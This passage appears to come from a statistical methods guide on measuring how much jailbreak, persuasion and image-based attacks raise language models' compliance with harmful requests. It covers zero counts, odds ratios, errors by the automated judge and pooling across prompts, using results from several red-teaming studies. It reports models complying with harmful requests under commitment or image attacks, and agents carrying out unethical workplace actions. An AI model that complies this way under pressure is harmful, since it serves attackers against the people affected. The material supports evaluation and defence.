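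*Improved estimation in cumulative link models* advises against fixed constants for general use because no single constant is best for all data and because the result depends on how the analyst lays out the data. If the 50 requests in the Qwen3-8B test came from five categories of ten, for example, an analyst could add 0.5 to each count within each category before combining the counts. The control would then gain 2.5 successes instead of 0.5, and the odds ratio would be 21 instead of 101.

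A corrected odds ratio needs a confidence interval even more than an ordinary one does. *Slamming the sham* (2019), which reanalyses trials that compared a treatment with a sham version of it, also adds 0.5 to each count when calculating the standard error. For 25 successes out of 50 against 0 out of 50, this method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 1,700 around the odds ratio of 101.

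### Wilson, Newcombe and exact intervals

The textbook interval for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. After 0 successes out of 50, it runs from 0% to 7.1%. Its upper limit is higher than the 5.8% above mainly because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

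Newcombe's interval for a percentage-point difference combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. For an attack that succeeds 25 times out of 50, the Wilson interval is 36.6% to 63.4%, so its lower limit is 13.4 points below the observed rate. The control's observed rate is 0%, and its upper limit is 7.1%. The lower limit for the difference is therefore 50 − √(13.4² + 7.1²), or about 35 points, and the same calculation with the opposite limits gives an upper limit of 63 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the attack rate, even though the control rate is 0%.

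Both intervals assume that responses are independent and have the same chance of success. Even if these assumptions hold, the intervals' error rates can differ from the nominal 5% when successes are rare. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) found that several intervals miss the true rate more or less often as the expected number of successes changes. In one analysis, this variation was visible below about eight expected successes. One of the intervals missed on one side up to 3.8% of the time, against a target of 2.5%.

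Exact methods calculate the probability of each possible table without assuming a large sample. The best known is Fisher's exact test, which treats the row and column totals as fixed. For the Qwen3-8B counts, the corresponding 95% interval for the odds ratio starts at about 11 and has no upper limit, which accurately reflects the data. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* points out that an analyst can't combine the test with the added halves, because it requires whole numbers. Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. A variant called mid-p narrows them by counting only half the probability of the observed table.

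Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, compared several methods on hypothetical trials in which one group had no events and 10% of the other group did. They put the group without events in the numerator, so the estimated ratio is zero instead of infinite. The next table inverts their limits to fit an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, compared with a control that has no successes. It shows the lower limit of each method's 95% interval for the ratio of the attack's success rate to the control's.

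| Method | 20 per group | 100 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to every cell (relative risk) | 0.34 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Exact Cornfield interval (odds ratio) | 0.19 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Mid-p Baptista–Pike interval (odds ratio) | 0.47 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Uniform prior on both rates (relative risk) | 0.41 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

With 20 responses per group, no method can rule out that the attack made compliance less likely. With 100, all the methods indicate that it made compliance more likely, but their estimates of the minimum effect differ by a factor of two. Möller and Ahrenfeldt prefer methods derived from probability to adding 1, which they consider ad hoc. They also object to the common practice of giving no interval when a group has no events, because a fall from 10% to 0% is stronger evidence of an effect than a fall from 10% to 1%.

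### Penalised regression and priors

Researchers who compare many models and conditions often use logistic regression, which estimates shifts in log-odds while adjusting for other variables. It cannot give a finite estimate for a condition with no successes, because the fit keeps improving as that condition's log-odds move towards minus infinity. Statisticians call this problem separation.

Firth's penalised regression adds a term that makes infinite estimates fit badly. For a plain two-by-two table, this is the same as adding half to each cell, so the Qwen3-8B odds ratio is again 101. In larger regression models, the method in effect adds one response per coefficient, half success and half failure, and spreads these responses across the observations according to how much each one influences the fit. This largely answers the objection about layout. *Improved estimation in cumulative link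 models* applied a related method to two layouts of the same data and got the same coefficient, −1.761, both times. Firth's method assumes that the regression model is correct, and it doesn't make an estimate based on no successes more precise.

In a Bayesian analysis, the assumptions are explicit in a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before any data are seen. Under a uniform prior, every control rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the updated distribution has an average of 1.9%, and the rate is below 5.7% with 95% probability. The Jeffreys prior, also common, is equivalent to starting with half a success and half a failure. It gives an average of 1.0% and a 95% limit of just under 4%.

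Analysts can also put a prior on the effect itself. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) collected 52,272 ratings of responses from four models to 363 attack scenarios, in English and Mexican Spanish. They gave the log-odds effects normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which they call weakly informative. They write that effects beyond ±4 have negligible probability, but under these priors the probability is about 5%. A log-odds effect of 4 is an odds ratio of about 55.

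Such a prior makes little difference to Ford and colleagues' main results, because they had thousands of ratings per model and overall success rates between 11% and 41%. It matters much more if the control has no successes. Holding the attack rate at 50% and the control count at 0 out of 50, the most probable odds ratio depends on the prior's standard deviation as follows:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable odds ratio |
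|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 229 |

All three priors are defensible, so an analyst who uses one should also show the results for others. It would be better to choose a prior using data from earlier models. If those models usually complied with 1% to 3% of plain requests, and the new model is similar to them, a prior that reflects this range is more informative than any all-purpose default.

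### A rise from 0.7% to 100%

In the 2025 persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, commitment raised compliance with one of the two requests from 0.7% (seven of 1,000 conversations) to 100.0% (all 1,000). This result is in the paper's results table but not on their web page, which instead gives the average over both requests, a rise from 10% to 100%.

Without a correction, the odds ratio is infinite. With one, it depends on the constant added to each cell:

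| Constant added | Odds ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124,000 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 265,000 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,400,000 | 14.2 |

The attack odds are about 1,000 divided by the constant, so halving the constant roughly doubles the odds ratio. Because the figure depends on the analyst's choice of constant, "265,000" is meaningless as a measure of how strong commitment is. The data do support a minimum odds ratio of roughly 20,000. With no failures in 1,000 conversations, the attack's true failure rate is below about 0.3%, and the control rate is probably below 1.4%.

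Other measures are easier to report. The uplift is 99.3 percentage points, and commitment overturned essentially all refusals. The estimated relative risk is 143, but this depends on only seven control successes, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 295.

For the other request, commitment raised compliance from 18.8% to 100.0%. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives an odds ratio of about 8,600, which is 31 times smaller than for the first request. Since both attack rates are 100%, this difference comes entirely from the control odds. The true failure rates under attack could each be anywhere below 0.3%, so the real odds ratios could differ by much more or much less than a factor of 31.

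Odds ratios are also unstable near the ceiling, where refusals are rare. With the liking principle, compliance fell from 99.9% to 99.6%, which gives an odds ratio of 0.25, but the control group had only one refusal. A second would have doubled the odds ratio to 0.50. Meincke and colleagues also tried the principles on GPT-4o, a larger model. Persuasion increased compliance in only half of the cases, and they attribute the lack of an increase in the others to floor and ceiling effects.

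### Studies that found no successes at all

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models that can operate software tools would carry out unethical workplace requests. Each model faced 6,480 cases, which combined 108 scenarios, five languages, six kinds of social pressure and two sets of system instructions, one neutral and one telling the model to refuse unethical requests. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) took no harmful actions in any of these cases.

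Replacing the ethical instructions with the neutral ones raised the rate of harmful actions across all models from 2.76% to 13.64%. Bonás and colleagues estimated the odds ratio with a logistic regression that gives each model its own baseline. They dropped the three models with no harmful actions because these caused separation. The odds ratio for the remaining 27 models is 11.47, with a 95% interval of 6.54 to 20.10.

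Dropping the three models is normal and reasonable practice. A baseline of minus infinity perfectly fits the data from a model with no harmful actions, whatever the instructions do to the odds. Such a model provides no information about the odds ratio, so including it would not have changed the estimate.

Because the regression excludes the three models that took no harmful actions in the test, its odds ratio of 11.47 describes only the other 27, not all 30 models that Bonás and colleagues set out to study. The excluded models are the safest ones, which a cautious buyer would care about most. Chance also partly determines which models are excluded. GPT-5 mini stayed in the regression with three harmful actions in 6,480 cases, but a model with that true rate would have a 5% chance of showing none. Excluding the three models also makes the effect in percentage points look larger, at about 12.1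 instead of 10.9.

Medical researchers have argued about the same practice when they combine trials, where the standard approach leaves out trials in which neither group had any events. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* gives an extreme example in which the combined effect was statistically significant without these trials but not with them, using a correction based on group sizes. Because that result depends on the correction, it doesn't prove that including the trials is right, but it does show that leaving them out can change the conclusion.

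Discarding whole tests that produce a zero is worse. *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies* notes that empty cells are most likely when samples are small or the true odds ratio is far from 1, so the discarded tests are not a random sample. In the example with a true control rate of 2%, discarding every test with no control successes would raise the average observed control rate to 3.1%. The geometric mean of the odds ratios in the remaining tests would be about 34 instead of 49.

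A count of zero also needs interpretation before it is used as evidence of safety. If the 6,480 cases were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on each of the three models' rates at 0.05%. But the cases are variations on 108 scenarios. If a model always responded to a scenario the same way, the effective sample size would be 108 and the limit would be about 3%. A model might also take no harmful actions because it can't use the tools. Bonás and colleagues checked for this with legitimate tasks that required the same operations. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of them, so its zero reflects refusal rather than inability, at least for the kinds of task they checked.

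In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of 313 requests when they came with one version of an image, and with 32% when they came with another. The researchers say the large contrast in their regression reflects the all-zero cell, so they treat it as descriptive and draw no conclusion from it. This was wise, particularly because the provider's filters had blocked requests at different rates in different conditions, so the comparison may partly measure the filters.

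Their interval for the zero rate is less satisfactory. They used bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the observed results, and report an interval of 0.00 to 0.00. As Möller and Ahrenfeldt explain, samples drawn from a set of zeros can only contain zeros, so the method always fails here. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%.

Chen and colleagues also found a success rate of zero, for GPT-4o, but reported it more usefully by including the highest score. Their judge scored responses from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a success. The highest of the 312 scores was 0.011, so the zero did not depend on the exact threshold. If many responses had scored 0.4, a slightly more lenient judge could have found a substantial success rate.

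### One control sample for several attacks

Researchers often test several attacks on a model against a single set of control responses. This saves money, but an unlucky control sample distorts every uplift in the same direction. If the true control rate is 2% and a sample of 50 contains no successes, every attack on that model looks stronger than it is. If the sample contains two successes, every odds ratio is about a fifth of what it would be with none.

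Error in the estimated control rate doesn't affect the ranking of attacks on the same model, because they share that estimate. It can distort claims about how large the effects are, and comparisons between models, since each model has its own control sample. Because the same error enters both the control rate and the uplift, it also makes uplift appear to fall as the control rate rises.

When attacks are compared with the same control, the scale determines how much of the error in their estimated effects is shared. With 50 responses per condition, a control rate of 2% and attack rates of 50%, the errors in two attacks' log-odds shifts have a correlation of 0.93. For differences in percentage points, the correlation is only 0.07, because an estimated rate near zero varies very little in points. Averaging the log-odds shifts of eight attacks therefore reduces the standard error only from 1.05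 to 1.02. With a separate control for each attack, the standard error of the average would be 0.37.

It is usually better to make the shared control larger than the attack samples. Suppose each of *k* attacks gets *n* responses and the control gets *m*. If all responses have the same variance, the squared error of each comparison is proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*m*, and the total number of responses is *kn* + *m*. For a fixed total, the error is smallest when *m* = *n*√*k*. With nine attacks, the control should be three times as large as each attack sample. Splitting 1,200 responses this way gives 100 to each attack and 300 to the control, and reduces the squared error by 20% compared with ten equal groups.

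The assumption of equal variability fails when the control rate is close to zero. In log-odds, the variance per response is 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is 4 at a rate of 50% and 51 at 2%. If the control rate is 2% and each of nine attacks succeeds 50% of the time, the control sample should be √*k* × √(51/4) times as large as each attack sample, or nearly 11 times with *k* = 9. The table compares the three ways of dividing 1,200 responses among the nine attacks and the control at these rates.

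| Division | Each attack | Control | Standard error, log-odds | Standard error, points | Chance of no control successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 120 | 120 | 0.68 | 4.7 | 9% |
| Square-root rule | 100 | 300 | 0.46 | 5.1 | 0.2% |
| Adjusted for log-odds | 61 | 651 | 0.38 | 6.4 | below 0.01% |

Giving the control group a larger share of the responses makes the log-odds shift more precise but the point difference less precise. A researcher who will report only the point difference should keep the groups about equal. The square-root rule is a reasonable compromise for reporting both. These standard errors are approximate and least reliable for the equal groups, where the researcher can expect only two or three control successes.

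### False positives from the judge

More responses don't help if the judge mislabels some of them. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is *p*, real successes contribute sensitivity × *p* to the observed rate, and real failures contribute false-positive rate × (1 − *p*):

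observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

When the true control rate is near zero, almost every response is a real failure, so false positives can account for much of the observed rate. For example, if the true success rates are 2% for the control and 50% for the attack, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would produce observed rates of 2.8% and 45.5%. About a third of the observed control rate would be false positives, and the odds ratio would fall from 49 to 29.

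The point difference falls from 48 to 42.7. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the observed difference equals the true difference times 0.89, which is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. Such errors therefore shrink all point differences by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. Ratios and log-odds shifts shrink most when the control rate is low, so their order can change.

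Any measure can be distorted if the judge's error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On one model, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, so the observed success rate is 60%. On the other, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16%, so the observed rate is 46%. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify a comparison.

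The average log-odds shift was 2.33 for the small models and 2.00 for the large ones, a gap of 0.33. Pal used the correction to test this gap, assuming a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The averages rose to 2.59 and 2.56, and the gap shrank to 0.03.

The correction affects the large models more because their control rates are lower. For Qwen2.5-72B, it lowers the control rate from an observed 1.8% to 0.9% and raises the log-odds shift from 2.06 to 2.80. For Llama-3.2-1B, the control rate changes only from 16.0% to 16.9%, and the shift rises only from 2.30 to 2.57.

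Pal chose the error rates for illustration rather than measuring them, so 0.03 is no more reliable than 0.33. With a false-positive rate of 1.5% and the same sensitivity, the formula gives averages of 2.64 for the small models and 3.18 for the large ones, which reverses the gap. Above about 1.8%, false positives would account for every control success on the three models with the lowest control rates, and their log-odds shifts would be undefined. A difference of half a percentage point in an unmeasured error rate therefore determines whether the attack affected small or large models more in log-odds.

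Judges of the type Pal used have a published false-positive rate of about 12% on their own validation set. The rate on plain requests must have been much lower, because otherwise false positives alone would have produced control rates of around 12% on every model, and the lowest were 1.8%. Pal suggests that straightforward refusals are easier to judge than borderline answers. If so, the false-positive rate is probably higher under attack than in the control condition, and a correction that uses the same rate for both is wrong.

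Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% takes a larger sample than most studies check by hand. Pal had a person recheck about 80 responses per model, covering both conditions. If 40 of them were real failures from the control condition and the judge had labelled all 40 correctly, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 real failures, all labelled correctly.

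When the control rate is close to zero, rereading every response that the judge counted as a success takes much less work than estimating the judge's false positive rate. The three models with the lowest control rates in Pal's study had only about seven such responses each, and a person who reads them all can remove the false positives directly. This would not find real successes that the judge missed, but a judge with 90% sensitivity that detected seven real successes would have missed only about one.

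## Combining prompts that differ in difficulty

A test's success rate is an average over its prompts, some of which are much easier for an attacker than others. Averaging can make the odds ratio for the test much smaller than the odds ratio for any single prompt in it. As a result, two models that an attack affects equally can look very different, even with unlimited data and a perfect judge.

### The same attack on two models

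Suppose model A complies 10% of the time with half the prompts in a test (the hard ones) and 90% of the time with the other half (the easy ones). Model B complies with every prompt 50% of the time, so both have an overall control rate of 50%. An attack then multiplies the odds of success by nine for every prompt on both models.

| | Control | Attack | Points | Relative risk | Refusals overturned | Odds ratio |
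|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hard prompts | 10% | 50% | 40 | 5.0 | 44% | 9 |
| Model A, easy prompts | 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 | 1.10 | 88% | 9 |
| Model A, all prompts | 50% | 74.4% | 24.4 | 1.49 | 49% | 2.9 |
| Model B, all prompts | 50% | 90% | 40 | 1.80 | 80% | 9 |

An evaluator who saw only the overall rates would conclude that model A resists the attack better. The attack did produce fewer additional successes on model A, because the success rate on its easy prompts could rise by only 10 percentage points. But the pooled odds ratio of 2.9 doesn't describe the attack's effect on any of model A's prompts, or an average of those effects.

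For the other three measures, model A's overall value lies between the values for hard and easy prompts. Epidemiologists call such measures collapsible, meaning the overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values. For example, the relative risk of 1.49 is the average of 5.0 and 1.10, weighted by each group's share of the control successes (10% and 90%). *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) shows that no such weights exist in general for the odds ratio.

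Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain why by plotting the success rate with treatment against the rate without it. For an odds ratio of 9, the attack rate is 9*c*/(1 + 8*c*), where *c* is the control rate. This curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the average of two points on it lies below it. Model A's control rates average 50%, where the curve is at 90%, but its two attack rates average only 74.4%. A constant point difference or relative risk gives a straight line, so the average of two points stays on the line.

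A constant odds ratio never predicts impossible rates because its curve starts at 0% and ends at 100%. The curve has to bend, since the only straight line between those points is the one where the attack has no effect. The curve for a constant probit difference bends for the same reason, so that measure is also non-collapsible. The refusal ratio avoids the problem because its line doesn't start at 0% and so can be straight. For example, if the control rate is 0%, an attack that overturns a quarter of refusals succeeds 25% of the time.

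In an example by Daniel and colleagues, a treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, but people's log-odds without the treatment are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The pooled odds ratio shrinks to only 1.6, because most people's probabilities are so close to 0% or 100% that a tenfold change in odds barely changes them.

### Confounding and Simpson's paradox

Adding prompt difficulty to a regression for model A raises the odds ratio from 2.9 to 9. The attack and control conditions used exactly the same prompts, so the increase is not due to confounding, which would require the conditions to differ in some other way that affects success. Researchers in many fields take an increase like this as a sign of confounding, but Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, calls it well established that adjustment can change an odds ratio without any confounding.

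Confounding would arise if the conditions used different mixes of prompts. Suppose 80% of the control prompts were easy but only 20% of the attack prompts were, perhaps because the evaluator's software failed to apply the attack to many of the easy ones. Model A's control rate would be 74% and its attack rate 60%, so the attack would appear to lower compliance even though it multiplied the odds of success by nine for every prompt. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It affects every measure, including the point difference, and collecting more responses from the same mixes doesn't remove it.

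Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, note that some writers use "Simpson's paradox" for any non-collapsibility, while others reserve it for reversals. They also show that comparing the pooled and adjusted odds ratios is an unreliable test for confounding. In their example, a treatment raises the response rate from 60% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 40% in a second group of the same size. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each group and 2.25 overall, without confounding. If the untreated sample instead has 1,500 people from the low-response group for every 1,000 from the other, its overall response rate drops from 40% to 36%. The pooled odds ratio is then 2.67, the same as in each group, even though it is now confounded.

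*Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on the geometry of effect measures, points out that non-collapsibility pulls an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it. *Regression and Causality* (2020) warns that the pooled and adjusted effects can have opposite signs, but that requires confounding or an effect that changes direction between groups. *Rothman diagrams* treats non-collapsibility as a lesser problem because a large gap between the pooled and adjusted odds ratios requires both a strong effect and large differences in risk between groups. Those conditions may be uncommon in epidemiology, but attacks on AI models often meet both.

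### How much the odds ratio shrinks

Suppose prompts' log-odds without the attack follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the attack adds the same amount to each. The pooled shift is then approximately:

pooled shift ≈ within-prompt shift ÷ √(1 + 0.346σ²)

*Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) credits early work on these shrinkage factors to Zeger and colleagues in 1988 and Neuhaus and colleagues in 1991. The constant 0.346 comes from replacing the logistic curve with a closely matching normal curve whose standard deviation is about 1.70. Differences in difficulty widen that curve to a standard deviation of √(1.70² + σ²), so the attack's shift is smaller relative to the curve's width. Dividing the new width by the old gives √(1 + σ²/1.70²), or √(1 + 0.346σ²).

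Bolker, in *estimation of intercept in binomial glmer*, a post to a statistics mailing list, gives the constant's exact value as (16√3/(15π))². He also quotes another textbook's version, which has 0.6 in place of 0.346. The 0.6 is probably a mistake, because it is close to the unsquared value, 16√3/(15π). Using it would overstate the shrinkage.

The next table applies the formula to an attack with a within-prompt odds ratio of 9, on a model whose typical prompt has a control rate of 50%. The last column comes from averaging the success rates numerically, without the approximation.

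| σ | Control rates of the middle 95% of prompts | Pooled odds ratio, formula | Pooled odds ratio, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 50% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 12% to 88% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2% to 98% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.3% to 99.7% | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The formula is less accurate for other distributions. The log-odds of Model A's prompts have a standard deviation of 2.2, for which the formula predicts a pooled odds ratio of 3.8. The actual value is 2.9, because the prompts form two separate groups instead of a bell curve.

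This matters when comparing models, because σ can differ between them. A model that nearly always answers some prompts and nearly always refuses others has a large σ. The same attack will have a smaller pooled odds ratio on that model than on one that sometimes answers and sometimes refuses each prompt.

### A study of prompts with and without images

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) reports results that can be used to check the formula. In the study, 26 testers wrote 363 pairs of adversarial prompts, with one prompt in each pair using only text and the other including an image. Four models received every prompt, and 17 annotators rated the responses for harm. Both versions were attacks, so the study compares two kinds of attack rather than an attack with a control.

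A mixed-effects logistic regression of the ratings estimated both the average effects and how much prompts vary. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.92. The coefficient for text-only prompts was 2.39, an odds ratio of 10.9 in favour of text. Dividing 2.39 by √(1 + 0.346 × 1.92²), or 1.51, gives a pooled shift of about 1.6 in log-odds.

The 2.39 advantage for text-only prompts applies only to GPT-4o, the reference model in Van Doren and Ford's regression, although they describe it as the advantage "overall". Adding the regression's interaction terms to 2.39 gives the coefficients for the other models. The observed shifts in the next table use the raw success rates, which Ford and colleagues later published to an extra decimal place.

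| Model | Success with image | Success with text only | Within-prompt shift | Pooled shift, formula | Pooled shift, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.4% | 30.1% | 2.39 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7.0% | 14.3% | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61.2% | 63.6% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45.4% | 31.9% | −1.00 | −0.66 | −0.57 |

The formula works well here, although the fit looks slightly better than it is, because the regression also controls for the annotator and the type of attack, which should shrink the pooled shifts a little further. The regression used the same ratings, so the match supports the approximation but doesn't show that the regression is the right model.

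The odds ratio of 10.9 and a pooled odds ratio from another paper are different quantities. GPT-4o's own pooled odds ratio is 4.7.

### Pairs of responses to the same prompt

The simplest way to estimate a within-prompt effect is to send every prompt once in each condition and record each pair of outcomes. Only pairs with different outcomes, called discordant pairs, provide information about the within-prompt odds ratio. The estimate of this ratio is the number of prompts that failed in the control condition and succeeded under attack, divided by the number that did the opposite.

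This works because a prompt's odds ratio equals the chance that only the attack succeeds divided by the chance that only the control succeeds. For a prompt with control rate *c* and attack rate *a*, those chances are *a*(1 − *c*) and *c*(1 − *a*). If every prompt has the same odds ratio, the totals also have that ratio, however much the prompts differ in difficulty. With 1,000 prompts, half hard and half easy, model A would produce about 274 pairs in which only the attack succeeded and 30 in which only the control did, a ratio of 9.

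Readers can't do this calculation when a paper publishes only the two success rates. In the Vicuna test by Nguyen and colleagues, 12 of 50 requests succeeded without the attack and 22 succeeded with it. The next table shows three ways the pairs could have produced these totals, along with the *p*-value from an exact McNemar test, which checks whether the two kinds of discordant pair are equally common.

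| Original successes kept | Gained | Lost | Discordant-pair odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0 | infinite | 0.002 |
| 8 | 14 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 22 | 12 | 1.8 | 0.12 |

In every row, the gain is 20 percentage points and the pooled odds ratio is 2.5, but the evidence ranges from strong to weak. In the last row, the paired odds ratio is lower than the pooled one. If the attack multiplied every prompt's odds by the same factor, this could happen only by chance, so it would suggest that the attack raises the success rate on some prompts and lowers it on others.

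### Several responses per prompt

The Mantel–Haenszel method extends the paired analysis to tests with several responses per prompt. Each prompt gets its own two-by-two table, and the method combines them as follows:

odds ratio = Σ(attack successes × control failures / *n*) ÷ Σ(attack failures × control successes / *n*)

Here *n* is the total number of responses to the prompt in both conditions, and Σ is the sum over prompts. With one response per condition, the formula reduces to the ratio of discordant pairs. For model A, the formula gives 9. It also works with zero counts, because a prompt that never succeeds in either condition adds nothing to either sum.

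This method estimates how much the attack multiplies the odds of success on a given prompt. If the true odds ratio varies between prompts, the result is a weighted average that gives the most weight to prompts with many control successes and many attack failures. Prompts that the model almost always refuses without the attack therefore get little weight, which is a drawback if those are the most dangerous.

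The method works for any grouping, including the seven principles in the 2026 persuasion study. Meincke and colleagues used equal numbers of conversations for each principle, so the published percentages are enough to calculate the odds ratio. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 2.09, while pooling the same rounded percentages gives 1.91. The two values are close because the control rates for the principles range only from 19% to 57%. Meincke and colleagues report that control rates varied widely between the six requests, so holding the request fixed as well would probably raise the odds ratio.

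### Why repeated responses are not independent

Sending the same prompt 20 times gives little information about how the model responds to other prompts. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 prompts at random from a pool like model A's, half hard and half easy, and collects 20 control responses to each. The standard error for the pool's control rate is 5.7 percentage points, because the sample could easily contain too many easy prompts or too many hard ones. Treating the 1,000 responses as independent would incorrectly give 1.6 points. One response per prompt would give a standard error of 7.1 points, so collecting 20 times as many responses reduces the error by only a fifth.

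Using the same prompts in both conditions removes most of this error from the comparison. With 20 responses per prompt in each condition, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 2.7 percentage points if both conditions use the same 50 prompts and 6.8 if each uses its own random sample of 50.

The right standard error also depends on which prompts the claim covers. If an evaluator wants to describe only the 50 prompts in the test, the choice of prompts isn't a source of error, and the standard error of the control rate is just 0.9 points. For example, Meincke and colleagues' 126,000 conversations give very precise rates, but only for their six requests and the prompts they wrote.

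In their study of attacks that use images, Chen and colleagues sensibly averaged the results of three responses to each of 313 prompts in each condition, so each prompt counted once. They then ran a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two conditions' results within prompts and counts how often a difference as large as the observed one appears. One change to the images lowered the success rate on the model Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 percentage points (*p* = 0.0001).

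A study can also collect several ratings of the same response. Van Doren and Ford had 47,408 ratings of only 2,904 responses, or about 16 ratings each. Their regression accounts for differences between prompts and between annotators, but not for which ratings share a response, so one unusually harmful response counts as about 16 separate pieces of evidence. For Pixtral 12B, they report that text-only prompts were significantly more successful (*p* = 0.011). The success rates were 63.6% and 61.2%, and with 363 responses each, a gap of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gap for GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

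### Mixed-effects regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression is useful when a test has several attacks, models and annotators, because it can estimate all their effects together. Its basic form is a version of the Rasch model, with a difficulty term for each prompt and a single effect for the attack. The regression treats the difficulty terms as draws from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's standard deviation, the σ in the shrinkage formula. The attack's coefficient serves the same purpose as the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio but relies on more assumptions.

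A model without a random slope assumes that the attack shifts every prompt's log-odds equally. Adding a random slope lets the effect vary between prompts and estimates by how much. If an attack works on some prompts and not on others, leaving out the slope also makes the standard error too small, because repeated responses to the same few prompts count as stronger evidence than they are.

A regression that covers several AI models can also assume that each prompt's relative difficulty is the same on every model. Van Doren and Ford give each prompt a single difficulty term, so a prompt that is easier than others on GPT-4o has to be easier by the same amount on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two developers may well have trained their models to refuse different things, in which case each prompt needs a separate term for each model.

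Ford and colleagues used the same basic structure in their 2026 follow-up, with difficulty terms for 363 prompts and separate terms for 18 raters. Every prompt appeared in English and Spanish, with and without an image, on all four models. Every condition therefore has the same mix of prompts, which rules out Simpson's paradox. However, each response received nine ratings and the regression again has no term for individual responses, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

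### Converting back to percentage points

None of these odds ratios measures how many more harmful answers an attack produces. An analyst can estimate this by using the regression to predict each prompt's success rate with and without the attack, averaging each set of predictions, and subtracting one average from the other. Epidemiologists call this standardisation. If every prompt was run in both conditions and the mix of prompts matches real use, subtracting the raw averages estimates the same difference without a regression. Standardisation is more useful when responses are missing or when the prompts must be reweighted to match real use.

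Converting the average log-odds directly into a percentage, as many programs do, gives the success rate for a typical prompt rather than the average success rate. Model A's average control log-odds are zero, so this conversion gives a rise from 50% to 90%, although none of its prompts has a control rate of 50% and its overall attack rate is 74.4%.

Van Doren and Ford's paper includes a table of such converted percentages. The next table compares their figures for GPT-4o with averages over normally distributed prompts and annotators, using their estimated standard deviations.

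| GPT-4o | With image | Text only | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt and annotator | 2.1% | 19.1% | 17.0 |
| Average over prompts and annotators | 7.7% | 29.4% | 21.7 |
| Raw rates | 8.4% | 30.1% | 21.7 |

The typical prompt's success rate with an image is about a quarter of the average rate, because a minority of easy prompts produces most of the successes. 2.1% would be a badly wrong estimate of how often GPT-4o gives harmful answers to such prompts.

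Daniel and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for obtaining pooled odds ratios from a regression and say researchers largely ignore it. They also warn against using "adjusted" to mean "within-group". An analyst can adjust for prompt difficulty to correct an imbalance between conditions and still report an effect for the whole set of prompts.

### Whether within-prompt odds ratios are useful

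Some statisticians consider a within-prompt odds ratio of little use. *Regression and Causality* argues that estimates conditional on many variables are "most often not useful" and advises against using logistic regression to estimate effects in a whole population. An AI company cares how many harmful answers its model gives, and the same odds ratio of 9 means 24 more per 100 prompts for model A but 40 more for model B.

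The within-prompt odds ratio also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Holding both the prompt and the annotator fixed gives a different value from holding only the prompt fixed. Daniel and colleagues say that there are many such odds ratios, each measuring a different quantity, so their estimates are not directly comparable. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, every prompt has a success rate of 0% or 100%, so there are no within-prompt odds to multiply.

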